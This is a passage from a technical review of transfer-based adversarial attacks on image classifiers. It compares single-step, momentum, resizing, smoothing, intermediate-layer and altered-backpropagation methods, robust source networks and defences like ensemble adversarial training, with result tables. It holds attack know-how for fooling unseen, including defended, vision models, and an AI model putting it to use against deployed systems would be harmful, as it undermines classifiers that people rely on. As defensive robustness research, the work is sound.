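A second set of tests limited the root-mean-square size of the perturbation to 16. Each step in these tests follows the gradient or the running total itself rather than its sign. A single-step attack moves the whole permitted length at once, while each step of a ten-step attack moves a tenth of it, so the total perturbation is as large only if all ten steps point in the same direction. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the success rates were 42.5% for one step, 42.3% for ten plain steps and 68.5% for ten steps with momentum. Momentum again gave the highest success rate, with a perturbation no larger than the single step's.

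The plain multi-step attack did better than the single-step attack on six pairs and worse on six, even though its perturbations were smaller. The single-step advantage in the original finding therefore disappeared, on average, when the attack did not use the gradient's sign and the limit was on the perturbation's overall size.

### Replacing the sign

Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues argued that the sign operation hurts transfer by enlarging near-zero gradient entries, whose signs are unreliable. On this account, momentum helps because summing the gradients across steps makes those signs more reliable. An attack that takes small steps for small entries should then transfer well without momentum.

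The Cut-and-Norm method first sets a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of the absolute gradient entries. It cuts the magnitude of every larger entry down to that threshold, then divides all the entries by their mean absolute value. The attack adds α times the result to the image and clips as usual. A very low threshold makes nearly all the entries equal in size, which is effectively the sign operation. Higher thresholds generally worked better, so the final version, the scaled-gradient attack described earlier, makes no cut.

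Their chosen-label tests, with a budget of 16 and ten steps, also covered success on the source models and the effect of random resizing, which the next part explains. These are averages over four choices of target:

| Attack | Average pixel change | Success on source models | Success on target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 3.2 | 91.2% | 0.8% |
| Momentum | 9.8 | 92.0% | 3.5% |
| Cut-and-Norm | 3.8 | 96.2% | 5.0% |
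| I-FGSM, random resizing | 3.2 | 79.0% | 9.8% |
| Momentum, random resizing | 10.1 | 76.7% | 21.0% |
| Cut-and-Norm, random resizing | 3.9 | 91.4% | 24.4% |

Although the average pixel change may understate the size of Cut-and-Norm's perturbations, they were also smaller than momentum's by root-mean-square. No pixel moves by more than 16, so the mean of the squared changes is at most 16 times the average change. This limits Cut-and-Norm's root-mean-square to √(16 × 3.8), or about 7.8. Momentum's is at least 9.8, because a root-mean-square is never below the average. Larger perturbations therefore can't explain why Cut-and-Norm transferred better on average.

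The comparison with I-FGSM is harder to interpret. By the same arithmetic, I-FGSM's root-mean-square size could be anywhere between 3.2 and 7.2, so replacing the sign could have enlarged the perturbation more than the rise from 3.2 to 3.8 suggests. Cut-and-Norm also fooled the source models more often. Some of its gain may therefore come from attacking the source models more effectively, which is hard to describe as less overfitting.

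*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) argues that I-FGSM and PGD, unlike the standard optimisation methods they resemble, use the gradient's sign only for empirical reasons. It proposes scaling the steps with a matrix built from momentum. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) shrinks the steps of a sign-based attack as it proceeds, and reports that this makes the momentum attack transfer better and keeps its success rate steadier as the number of steps changes. Shrinking the steps did little for plain I-FGSM in the earlier tests, so the benefit may depend on having a reliable direction to follow.

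### Random resizing

Training on randomly altered images is a standard way to stop a network from overfitting, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to attacks. At each step, with a probability of one half, the attack enlarges the current 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 330-pixel square of zeros. It computes the gradient through this altered copy but adds the step to the unaltered image. These gradients should do little to strengthen a perturbation that works only at exact pixel positions.

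They used 5,000 images, a budget of 15 and a step size of 1, and took the step count from the 2016 experiments. When transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception v3, I-FGSM succeeded on 20.8% of images without resizing and 53.8% with it, compared with 34.4% for FGSM. Both multi-step attacks fooled ResNet-152 itself on about 99% of images. They had the same budget, step size and number of steps, so only the resizing can account for the 33-point gain.

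Resizing doesn't seem to improve transfer by making the perturbations larger. In a table from Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues, it left I-FGSM's average pixel change at 3.2 but raised chosen-label success on the target from 0.8% to 9.8%. Momentum tripled the average change and raised success much less.

Success on the source models fell from 91.2% to 79.0% in the same test, as expected if the attack was overfitting them less. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they attacked six networks together and tested on a seventh. As they raised the probability of resizing from 0 to 1, success rose on the held-out network and fell on the six sources. Extra steps did not reduce transfer. With the step size fixed at 1, transfer kept improving from 15 to 31 steps. When they made the steps shorter and more numerous by the rule α = ε/T, the resizing attack's transfer hardly changed, whereas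 plain I-FGSM loses transfer under that rule.

Momentum and resizing seem to fix partly different problems. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception v3, momentum raised I-FGSM's success rate by 29 percentage points, resizing raised it by 33, and the two together raised it by 58. If both fixed the same problem, adding the second should have helped much less.

### A case where resizing does harm

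Resizing can help or hurt transfer depending on the source model, which suggests that it does more than prevent overfitting. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added resizing to a momentum attack with ten steps of 2 and a budget of 16, and varied only the source model. Averaged over four target networks, resizing raised the success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

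The usual procedure combines two changes, since random padding also shifts the image. Jiang and Chen separated them in a further experiment with six source models and three targets, using a version that enlarges the image slightly:

| Image used for the gradient | Ordinary sources | Adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 47.3% | 73.5% |
| Resized | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| Shifted | 57.1% | 71.4% |
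| Resized and shifted | 60.2% | 61.5% |

Shifting and resizing both helped on ordinary source networks, with shifting helping more, but resizing caused most of the harm on adversarially trained ones.

Their proposed explanation is noise in the gradient. When they added random noise of at most one unit per pixel to an image, the average cosine similarity between the new and original gradients was about 0.64 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 on the adversarially trained one. Averaging over altered copies can therefore remove noise from the ordinary model's gradient, but the adversarially trained model's gradient has little noise to remove. To measure this, they averaged the gradients from 20 randomly altered copies of each image and divided the variance of that average by the variance of a single clean gradient. The ratio was 0.06 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.4 for the adversarially trained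 one. It was below 1 for all six ordinary models and above 1 for eight of the nine adversarially trained models. The alteration pulled the gradient away from its original value by a similar amount in both groups, but only the models with noisy gradients benefited much from the averaging.

The removable part of this "overfitting" is a rapidly varying component of the source model's gradient. This fits the idea that each gradient combines a part common to many networks with a part specific to one network. Removing the rapidly varying component helps little if the source model doesn't have much of it.

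Jiang and Chen call their mechanism a candidate, and some of their results don't fit it. The ninth adversarially trained model had a variance ratio of 0.03, so resizing should have helped, but it reduced transfer by 6.6 points. They also derived a threshold from the theory and fixed it in advance, but it correctly predicted the direction of resizing's effect for only two of seven new source models. In addition, the variance measurement doesn't fully match the attack, because it averages 20 copies, while the attack draws one per step and relies on momentum to combine them.

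They also checked when the effect arises. Resizing changed how well the signs of the source and target gradients agreed at the clean image, but this change did not predict which images would have a different outcome. The average agreement over all ten steps was modestly predictive, with a median correlation of 0.22 across eight pairs of networks. This suggests that measurements at the starting point miss much of what distinguishes one multi-step attack from another.

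### Smoothing the gradient

Shifting can also be approximated without computing any extra gradients. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of an image. Shifts of up to seven pixels each way would need 225 gradients per step. They assumed instead that the gradient hardly changes when the image shifts. Averaging the shifted-back gradients then amounts to blurring the original one with a 15 × 15 kernel W, and the single-step version becomes

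x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y))

The justification has a flaw. If shifting an image made no difference at all to a network, each shifted copy would give the same loss as the original and the same gradient with respect to the original pixels. Averaging those gradients would give the ordinary gradient, with no blur. It is safer to describe the method as giving neighbouring pixels similar changes.

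The most useful result comes from applying smoothing to FGSM, the single-step attack. With Inception v3 as the source, smoothing raised FGSM's success rate against an adversarially trained Inception v3 from 15.6% to 28.2%, and the multi-step momentum attack's from 20.5% to 35.8%. Across all eight defences tested, the average gain was about 13 percentage points for FGSM and 15 for the momentum attack. Three of the defences were adversarially trained networks, and five were systems that alter the image before or while classifying it.

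The raw gradient evidently already contains fine detail that transfers badly to these defences, since smoothing helps even FGSM. FGSM takes only one step, so smoothing can't be fixing a problem specific to multi-step attacks. A larger perturbation can't explain the gain either, because FGSM changes practically every pixel by the full budget with or without smoothing. The multi-step results are less clean evidence because smoothing also enlarges the perturbation in those attacks. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues found that it raised I-FGSM's average pixel change from 3.4 to 4.3 in their tests on defended networks.

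Smoothing helped less consistently against ordinary networks. With a smaller 7 × 7 kernel, it raised the success rate of FGSM examples made on Inception v3 from 35.9% to 37.3% against Inception v4, and from 49.7% to 62.0% against VGG-16. Dong, Pang and colleagues suggested that defended networks base their predictions on different regions of the image from ordinary ones. Another possible explanation is that coarse patterns survive denoising and compression better, as the results with photographs of printed images suggested. However, Jiang and Chen report that smoothing lowered transfer from adversarially trained sources by 18.4 points, more than random resizing did.

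### Aiming at a layer inside the network

The attacks so far all raise the loss at the network's output. Huang, Katsman and colleagues used an earlier layer in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). Their attack has two stages. It first makes an ordinary adversarial image x′ and records how this changes the output of some layer l, written Fₗ(x′) − Fₗ(x). It then starts again from the clean image and looks for a new image x″ that makes

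(Fₗ(x″) − Fₗ(x)) · (Fₗ(x′) − Fₗ(x))

as large as possible within the same pixel budget. This rewards a large change at that layer in roughly the direction that the first attack found. The budget limits how far the pixels can move, but the change inside the network can still grow.

To keep the number of steps equal, they compared twenty steps of an ordinary attack with ten steps of that attack followed by ten of the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the momentum attack on a ResNet-18 caused 64.9% error on a DenseNet-121, and the two-stage version caused 69.6%. On the ResNet-18 itself, error fell from 94.3% to 88.7%. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary attack overfits to the source network. But with DenseNet-121 as the source, the new attack was stronger on both the source and the targets, so an attack can transfer better without becoming weaker on its source.

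The gain was much larger for Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 15.6% to 58.3% on the same pair of networks. However, that attack is designed to find small perturbations, and the second stage probably enlarged them considerably. The experiment matches the number of steps but does not match the average pixel change.

To test the role of direction more directly, Huang and colleagues made a perturbation designed to fool all four networks in the study and compared it with one from I-FGSM on ResNet-18. The changes that the two perturbations caused pointed in quite different directions in ResNet-18's early layers and in more similar directions in later ones. When the team used the shared perturbation to guide the second stage, transfer improved substantially at the early layers, where I-FGSM's direction was worst, and hardly at all at the later ones. This isn't a realistic attack, because making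 the guide requires the target models, but it helps diagnose where I-FGSM's direction limits transfer.

Later work treats both the direction and the size of the disturbance inside the network as important. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) notes that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally go with higher transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that the attack's second stage inevitably drifts from the direction meant to guide it, which may weaken the attack. They instead use a single stage that seeks a large change and an effective direction together. Perturbation size may therefore matter when it is measured in the network's internal representation rather than in the pixels.

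### Choice of baseline and settings

Together, these experiments show that the direction of a perturbation affects transfer independently of the size of its pixel changes. Smoothing improved FGSM at a fixed size, resizing improved I-FGSM at the same average size, and momentum beat single steps that were at least as large. The evidence for overfitting in the strict sense is weaker, because comparing final success rates can't show whether the later steps lowered the target model's loss. Smoothing helps a single step almost as much as it helps ten, which suggests that part of the problem is already present in the first gradient.

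The size of the gains is harder to interpret because the baseline was often weak. Plain I-FGSM transfers far better when it takes more and longer steps than the usual ten of size 1.6, so some of the benefit of adding momentum to the ten-step version could come from compensating for steps that are too short. A fair test would tune each attack's step size separately and compare perturbations of equal root-mean-square size.

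Jiang and Chen show how much such settings can matter. They ran nominally the same momentum attack, transferring from a ResNet-50 to a transformer called Swin-B, with two software libraries that differ in their default step count, step size and image preparation. The attack succeeded on 40.9% of images with one library and 23.9% with the other. Adding random resizing raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points with the first library and 0.2 with the second.

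## Experiments that change the source or target network

Kurakin and colleagues had a practical reason for the 2016 transfer experiment. They had trained an Inception v3 on single-step perturbations, which it then resisted well, but multi-step attacks computed on the trained network still fooled it. They thought this mattered less than it seemed, because poor multi-step transfer would indirectly protect the network from attackers without access to it. Such attackers would have to transfer perturbations from another network, and the single-step perturbations that transfer better were the kind the network had learned to resist.

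### A defence that distorts its own gradient

Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, tested this inference on the same network. Single-step least-likely perturbations with a budget of 16 caused 26.6% error when computed on the adversarially trained network itself, and 35% to 36% when transferred from three ordinary networks. The error on clean images was 22.0%. On ordinary networks, the attack did better with full access to the target than without it, as expected.

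The reversal comes from how the defence trains the network. Each training step uses the network's own gradient to perturb an image, then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The loss can be low either because the network resists every perturbation within the budget or because its gradient points in an unhelpful direction, so that the single-step attack computes a weak perturbation.

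Suppose, in an invented one-pixel example, that raising the pixel by 16 fools a network and lowering it by 16 is harmless. If training adds a small dip in the loss just above the clean value, that is enough to make the slope at the clean value negative, so FGSM lowers the pixel and fails. FGSM on another network without the dip still raises the pixel, and the resulting perturbation fools the first network.

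Several measurements suggest that something similar happened to the trained Inception v3. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a strong multi-step attack reached, but on the trained one it reached only 7%. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. The average gradient was longer on the trained network (0.17) than on the ordinary one (0.10), so the loss hadn't become flat around the images.

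The clearest evidence comes from the attack that takes a random step of half the budget before its gradient step. It raised error on the adversarially trained network from 26.6% to 64.8%. Replacing the random step with a gradient step gave only 58.3%, so the gradient at the clean image was a less effective first step than a random direction. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. On the ordinary network, the gradient step was more effective than the random one (86.3% error against 80.0%).

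Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against Inception v4, causing 31.1% error compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to recognise the attack, perturbations computed on it should still have fooled other networks.

Kurakin and colleagues were therefore wrong only about single-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that multi-step attacks did transfer less well than FGSM, but that the trained network was much less resistant to transferred single-step attacks than it had seemed when attacked using its own gradient.

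### Ensemble adversarial training

If a network can weaken the perturbations it trains on, one remedy is to compute some of them on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues called this ensemble adversarial training. They perturbed half of the images in each training batch with the single-step least-likely method, computing the perturbations sometimes on the network in training and sometimes on one of several already trained networks with fixed weights. The network in training can't change the fixed networks' gradients, so it can lower its loss on their perturbations only by resisting them.

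They then transferred attacks from three networks that had played no part in the training. For each defended network they ran 20 attacks, using five single-step and multi-step methods on each of the three sources and on all three together. These are top-1 error rates on 10,000 images, except for the clean column, which uses the full test set:

| Network | Clean | Single-step attack on itself | Worst of 20 transferred attacks |
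|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, trained on its own perturbations | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, with two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, with three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on its own perturbations | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
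| Inception-ResNet v2, with two other networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training with other networks made Inception v3 slightly less accurate on clean images and easier to fool with attacks that used its own gradient, but harder to fool with transferred attacks. The worst transferred attack added 18.8 percentage points to its clean error under the original training, and 9 to 10 points when it trained with other networks. The results on handwritten digits were less consistent. For one small network, adding one fixed network to the training raised the worst-case error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while adding three lowered it to 29.8%.

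FGSM attacks were the strongest transferred attacks. Multi-step attacks did less damage only because they transferred poorly. When Tramèr and colleagues computed a multi-step attack directly on a defended network, it worked about as well as it had against the original defence. Ensemble adversarial training therefore still relied on the indirect protection that Kurakin and colleagues had described.

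Later multi-step attacks have weakened the protection that ensemble adversarial training provides. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) computed a multi-step attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested it on an Inception network trained with this defence. The attack succeeded on 14% of images with a perturbation budget of about 8, 31% with about 13 and 76% with about 26. The Inception network was trained for budgets up to 16, which covers the first two but is well below the third.

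### Computing one perturbation on several source models

Other experiments change the source network but keep the target fixed. Liu and colleagues proposed computing a single perturbation on several networks at once. The attack can raise the average of the networks' losses. A change that raises the loss of only one of N networks then adds just 1/N of that increase to the average, and decreases in the other networks' losses may cancel it.

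In the two-pixel example from the first section, the source model's loss rises by 5u + 1.5v − uv. If we add a second source whose loss bends the other way, rising by 5u + 1.5v + uv, the bends cancel and the average loss rises by 5u + 1.5v. A multi-step attack on the average now goes to (4, 4) and stays there. This raises the target's loss by 26, compared with 20 after four steps and 14 after eight when the attack used only the first source. The bends in real networks won't cancel exactly, and averaging would not remove a bend that all the sources share but the target lacks.

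*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) compares two ways to use saved copies of a network as the source of an attack. The copies come from an earlier method, which continues training a ResNet-50 for ten passes through the data at a high learning rate and saves copies along the way. An attacker can average the copies' weights into one network, or use the copies separately so that no single one determines the perturbation. The comparison is fairly controlled because both options use the same architecture, data and training run. With 50 attack steps and a perturbation budget of 4, the average success rate over ten ImageNet targets was 38.7% with the averaged network and 53.5% with the separate copies, which did better on every target.

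More sources don't always help, however. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacking their three source networks together was no stronger than attacking them one at a time. Guo and colleagues added Inception v3 to ResNet-50 as a second source and reported an average success rate of 78.9% at a budget of about 13. On the four targets other than these two networks, ResNet-50 alone had averaged 79.2%. If the reported average leaves out both sources, as their other averages do, adding the second network did not improve transfer. Their attack already altered how gradients pass through the network, which may have removed much of what a second source would have cancelled.

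### Changing how gradients pass through the source

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that perturbations transfer because networks are close to linear. Guo and colleagues reasoned that a more linear source should then produce better perturbations. Most of a network's nonlinearity comes from its activation functions, usually ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Guo and colleagues removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on small CIFAR-10 images and used it to attack another network with a budget of about 8. I-FGSM's success rate rose from 64% to 77%, but FGSM's fell from 40% to 29%. After some retraining restored the altered network's accuracy, both rates were higher than with the original network, at 91% and 55%.

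Their final method, linear backpropagation, needs no retraining because it changes only the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at every ReLU that had a negative input. Linear backpropagation runs the image through the network as usual, so the predictions and loss stay correct, but then computes the gradient as if the ReLUs in the later layers had passed every input through unchanged. This gradient ignores which of those ReLUs a particular image activates in a particular network, although it isn't the true gradient of the loss.

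The skip gradient method, from *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), instead changes how the gradient passes back through a ResNet. Each ResNet block adds the output of a small module f to its own input z, giving z + f(z). The direct route that z takes around the module is called a skip connection. In simplified notation, the block multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′, and the method changes this to 1 + γf′, where γ is less than 1. This scales the gradient along a route through three modules by γ³, or one eighth if γ is 0.5, and leaves the gradient along the route that uses only skip connections unchanged.

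Guo and colleagues tested both changes with FGSM and I-FGSM. They used 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly, and gave I-FGSM 300 steps of size 1. These are average success rates on five ImageNet networks, with a ResNet-50 as the source:

| Attack | Budget about 8 | Budget about 13 | Budget about 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.2% | 36.1% | 56.0% |
| FGSM, skip gradient | 23.7% | 33.1% | 53.2% |
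| FGSM, linear backpropagation | 28.6% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| I-FGSM | 22.2% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| I-FGSM, skip gradient | 32.0% | 52.1% | 81.4% |
| I-FGSM, linear backpropagation | 46.2% | 75.5% | 96.9% |

Linear backpropagation raised the multi-step attack's success rate by 24 to 37 points and the single-step attack's by only 2 to 4. The skip gradient method improved the multi-step attack by 10 to 18 points but made the single-step attack, FGSM, about 3 points worse. *Skip Connections Matter* and a later paper on the same method, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), both say it can be used with any gradient-based attack, which may be true even though it did not improve FGSM here.

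The better backward pass helped the multi-step attack more than it helped FGSM, whereas smoothing the gradient helped FGSM almost as much as a multi-step attack against defended networks. If the gradient at the clean image were the whole problem, the better backward pass should also have helped both attacks about equally. The results suggest that ordinary gradients hurt transfer more in the later steps than in the first. I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on every image with or without either change, so a weaker attack on the source can't explain the better transfer.

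Another possible explanation is that both changes made the gradients reverse less often, which would enlarge the multi-step attack's perturbations but not FGSM's. Guo and colleagues did not report average perturbation sizes, so their results can't separate the effect of better directions from that of larger perturbations.

Without either change, FGSM transferred better at the smallest budget and I-FGSM at the two larger ones. Too few steps can't explain FGSM's lead at the smallest budget, because I-FGSM took 300 steps of size 1, far more than a pixel needs to move by 8. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19 as the source and a budget of about 8, linear backpropagation also helped the single-step attack considerably, raising its average success rate from 35.6% to 49.2%. The multi-step attack's rate rose from 51.5% to 78.4%. The single-step attack's gain from linear backpropagation evidently depends on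 the source network and the images.

### Training a better source

The source network can also be trained differently. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s adversarially trained against very small perturbations. One was trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, a perturbation of norm 0.1 changes each pixel value by about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the attack's budget was 16.

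The attack took 300 steps with momentum, random resizing and smoothing, and each image had a randomly assigned chosen label. These are the rates at which four targets gave that label:

| Source's training perturbations (maximum L2 norm) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

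Springer and colleagues report that targeted attacks transferred better to two convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT and CLIP, when the source network was slightly robust. CLIP had learned to match images with captions instead of learning ImageNet's labels. Stronger adversarial training of the source reduced the gain on the convolutional networks but increased it on the transformers. Slight robustness also improved untargeted transfer. The study did not test a single-step attack.

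Springer and colleagues attributed the improved transfer to features shared by the source and target, and tested this without using class labels. They perturbed one image until the source's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to an unrelated image, then checked whether the target's second-to-last layer also responded similarly to the two. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a source adversarially trained at 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at 5. The attack results rose and fell in a similar way. Springer and colleagues suggested that a very robust network does not use many of the features that ordinary networks use, so its perturbations do not change those features.

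*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) connects the effect to the source network's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. It derives a lower bound on transfer that rises with gradient similarity.

Gubri and colleagues tested how the length of the source network's training affects transfer. They attacked a ResNet-50 after every pass through the CIFAR-10 training data and found that transfer peaked soon after the training procedure cut the learning rate, then declined. Average success on nine targets was 70.5% at the peak and 56.7% at the end of training. In this case, the source network becomes too specialised during training, before any attack begins.

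Gubri and colleagues proposed that stopping a source network's training early improves transfer because long training leads into sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the training loss steeply. Their proposal concerns flatness in the network's weights, whereas the theories discussed earlier concern flatness around the altered image. Another explanation is that networks learn robust features before fragile ones, so stopping early leaves a source with more robust features. But when Gubri and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 altered to contain mostly robust or mostly fragile features, early stopping improved transfer from both.

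To find flatter minima, they used a training method that moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The usual distance is 0.05. They chose 0.4, which made the network a less accurate classifier but a better source. Their ImageNet tests put several of these ideas under the same attack, with 50 steps and a budget of 4. All the sources are ResNet-50s:

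| Source | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | Average of ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.2% | 16.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 27.4% | 18.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% | 19.8% |
| Ordinary, skip gradient | 40.6% | 31.9% | 13.2% | 4.1% | 29.3% |
| Flat minimum | 70.3% | 58.2% | 20.5% | 4.0% | 48.7% |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.5% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 17.4% | 49.9% |

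Replacing the source network nearly tripled the average success rate without any change to the attack. This increase is much larger than most of the differences between single-step and multi-step attacks in earlier comparisons. But all of these attacks were multi-step, so the table can't show whether FGSM would have gained as much from the better sources.

### Whether robust networks make better sources

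Two studies from late 2025 seem to conflict on whether adversarially trained source networks produce perturbations that transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) concludes that they do. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found no correlation between a source's robustness and transfer.

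Awad and colleagues trained 36 ImageNet architectures to resist perturbations of up to 2 per pixel value. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as sources and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack could change each pixel value by up to 16, and it combined momentum with gradients averaged over 20 versions of the image at different brightness levels. They measured the targets' accuracy on 2,000 perturbed images.

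Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 existing models and ran nine attacks, all with smaller budgets of 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection that rates models at those same budgets. They measured error rates. Subtracting each group's error on clean images puts the ImageNet results of both studies on one scale, in percentage points of added error:

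| | Ordinary targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ordinary sources | 45 | 16 |
| Awad and colleagues, defended sources | 52 | 51 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ordinary sources | 33 | 2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, defended source of median robustness | 8 | 4 |

In both studies, defended sources worked better than ordinary sources against defended targets. Against ordinary targets, defended sources did slightly better in one study and far worse in the other.

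Differences in perturbation budget are a likely reason that results for adversarially trained sources vary. Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the perturbation that their sources had trained to resist. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with the budget at which their defended sources had been chosen for robustness, so few changes within that budget may have been effective. Springer and colleagues, and Jiang and Chen, used a budget of 16 and found that adversarially trained sources transferred better to ordinary networks. Gubri and colleagues used a budget of only 4, but their source had trained against far smaller perturbations. Varying the budget and the source's robustness together on the same set of networks would test this explanation more directly.

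The results of one of the nine attacks in the second study fit this explanation. Before computing a perturbation, this attack trains the source further on ordinary images, which probably removes much of the source's robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 source, it caused 95% error on ordinary targets, while none of the other eight attacks caused more than 33%.

Fenaux and colleagues found the lack of correlation in a separate, narrower test. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one source from each tenth of the ranking and attacked the other defended models. The correlation coefficients lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, a coefficient's magnitude must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also compared defended sources only with one another, so it provides little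 evidence on whether they are better than ordinary ones.

Adversarial training can make a network an unusually good or an unusually poor source, depending on the training method. The Inception v3 trained on its own single-step perturbations became a worse source for single-step attacks because its gradient was misleading. Springer and colleagues trained their sources against multi-step perturbations, which are harder for a network to weaken with a misleading gradient.

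### Between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Convolutional networks build up their predictions from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas vision transformers compare patches from across the whole image. The pairwise results from Awad and colleagues show how much this difference affects transfer. These are the average accuracies of ordinary targets under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

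| Source and target | Ordinary source | Adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27% | 22% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 52% | 35% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 41% | 34% |
| Transformer to transformer | 34% | 39% |

On clean images, the convolutional targets averaged 77% accuracy and the transformer 84%. Attacks from ordinary sources of both types transferred less well to the other type. Adversarially training the source helped most when convolutional networks attacked the transformer, lowering its accuracy by a further 18 points. The last row has only one pair, a small ViT attacking a larger one, and there the ordinary source did better.

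The same exception appears within convolutional families. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced a DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8%, while attacks made on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12%. With EfficientNet-B0 as the source and EfficientNet-B7 as the target, the corresponding figures were 14% and 23%. Closely related networks probably share many of the fragile features that adversarial training removes, so attacks transfer less well between them when the source no longer has those features.

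The source network's architecture can matter more than its training. Attacks made on an ordinarily trained EfficientNet-B0 lowered average accuracy across all eight ordinarily trained targets to 23%, which was lower than with three of the four adversarially trained sources.

Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage of adversarially trained source networks to the parts of an image those networks use. In their example, such a network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. Networks that process images differently could still all rely on the bird's shape. The example is only an illustration, but results from Gubri and colleagues fit this explanation. Attacks made on a source trained for a flat minimum and on one given slight adversarial training had nearly the same average success over ten targets, but against the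 vision transformer ViT-B they succeeded 4.0% and 17.4% of the time, respectively. A flatter minimum seems to remove peculiarities of one convolutional network, whereas adversarial training may also change which features the network relies on.

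## Targeted attacks and tests on commercial systems

Most comparisons between FGSM and multi-step attacks count any wrong answer as a success. But when only one particular wrong label counts, a single step almost never works, and hundreds of steps often transfer much better than twenty.

### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

In an invented example, two networks both give a photograph of a dog scores of 10 for "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 1 for "aeroplane". A perturbation computed on the first network lowers its "dog" score by 6 and raises its "aeroplane" score by 12, so that network predicts "aeroplane". If half of each change carries over to the second network, its scores become 7 for "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 7 for "aeroplane", and it predicts "wolf". The perturbation has transferred as an untargeted attack, because lowering "dog" by a little more than 2 is enough to cause an error, but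 it has failed as a targeted attack, which requires "aeroplane" to overtake every other class.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2016. Their 100-step targeted attack produced the chosen label for all 100 images on the source model, but for only 0% to 4% on other networks. Untargeted perturbations of about the same size fooled those networks on 61% to 95% of images. Larger perturbations did not improve targeted transfer. Even when the chosen label only had to be among the target model's five most probable classes, the attack succeeded on at most 10% of images.

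*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also reports that strong targeted transfer is hard to find, with an average expected rate of about 0.02. Targeted attacks may also transfer less well when there are more possible outputs. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, argues that a more precise target makes transfer harder. An attack on a ten-class image classifier has ten possible target labels, while there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word transcripts.

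A single step usually misses the chosen label even on the source model, and Liu and colleagues found this however large they made the step. A single-step attack can only reach points on one straight line from the clean image, and that line may never enter the region where the network predicts the chosen label. Their map of predictions around one image contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible classes for each network. They offered this count only as a partial explanation, and because the map follows an untargeted gradient, a line computed for a particular label might do better. A multi-step attack can turn towards the chosen label as the gradient changes.

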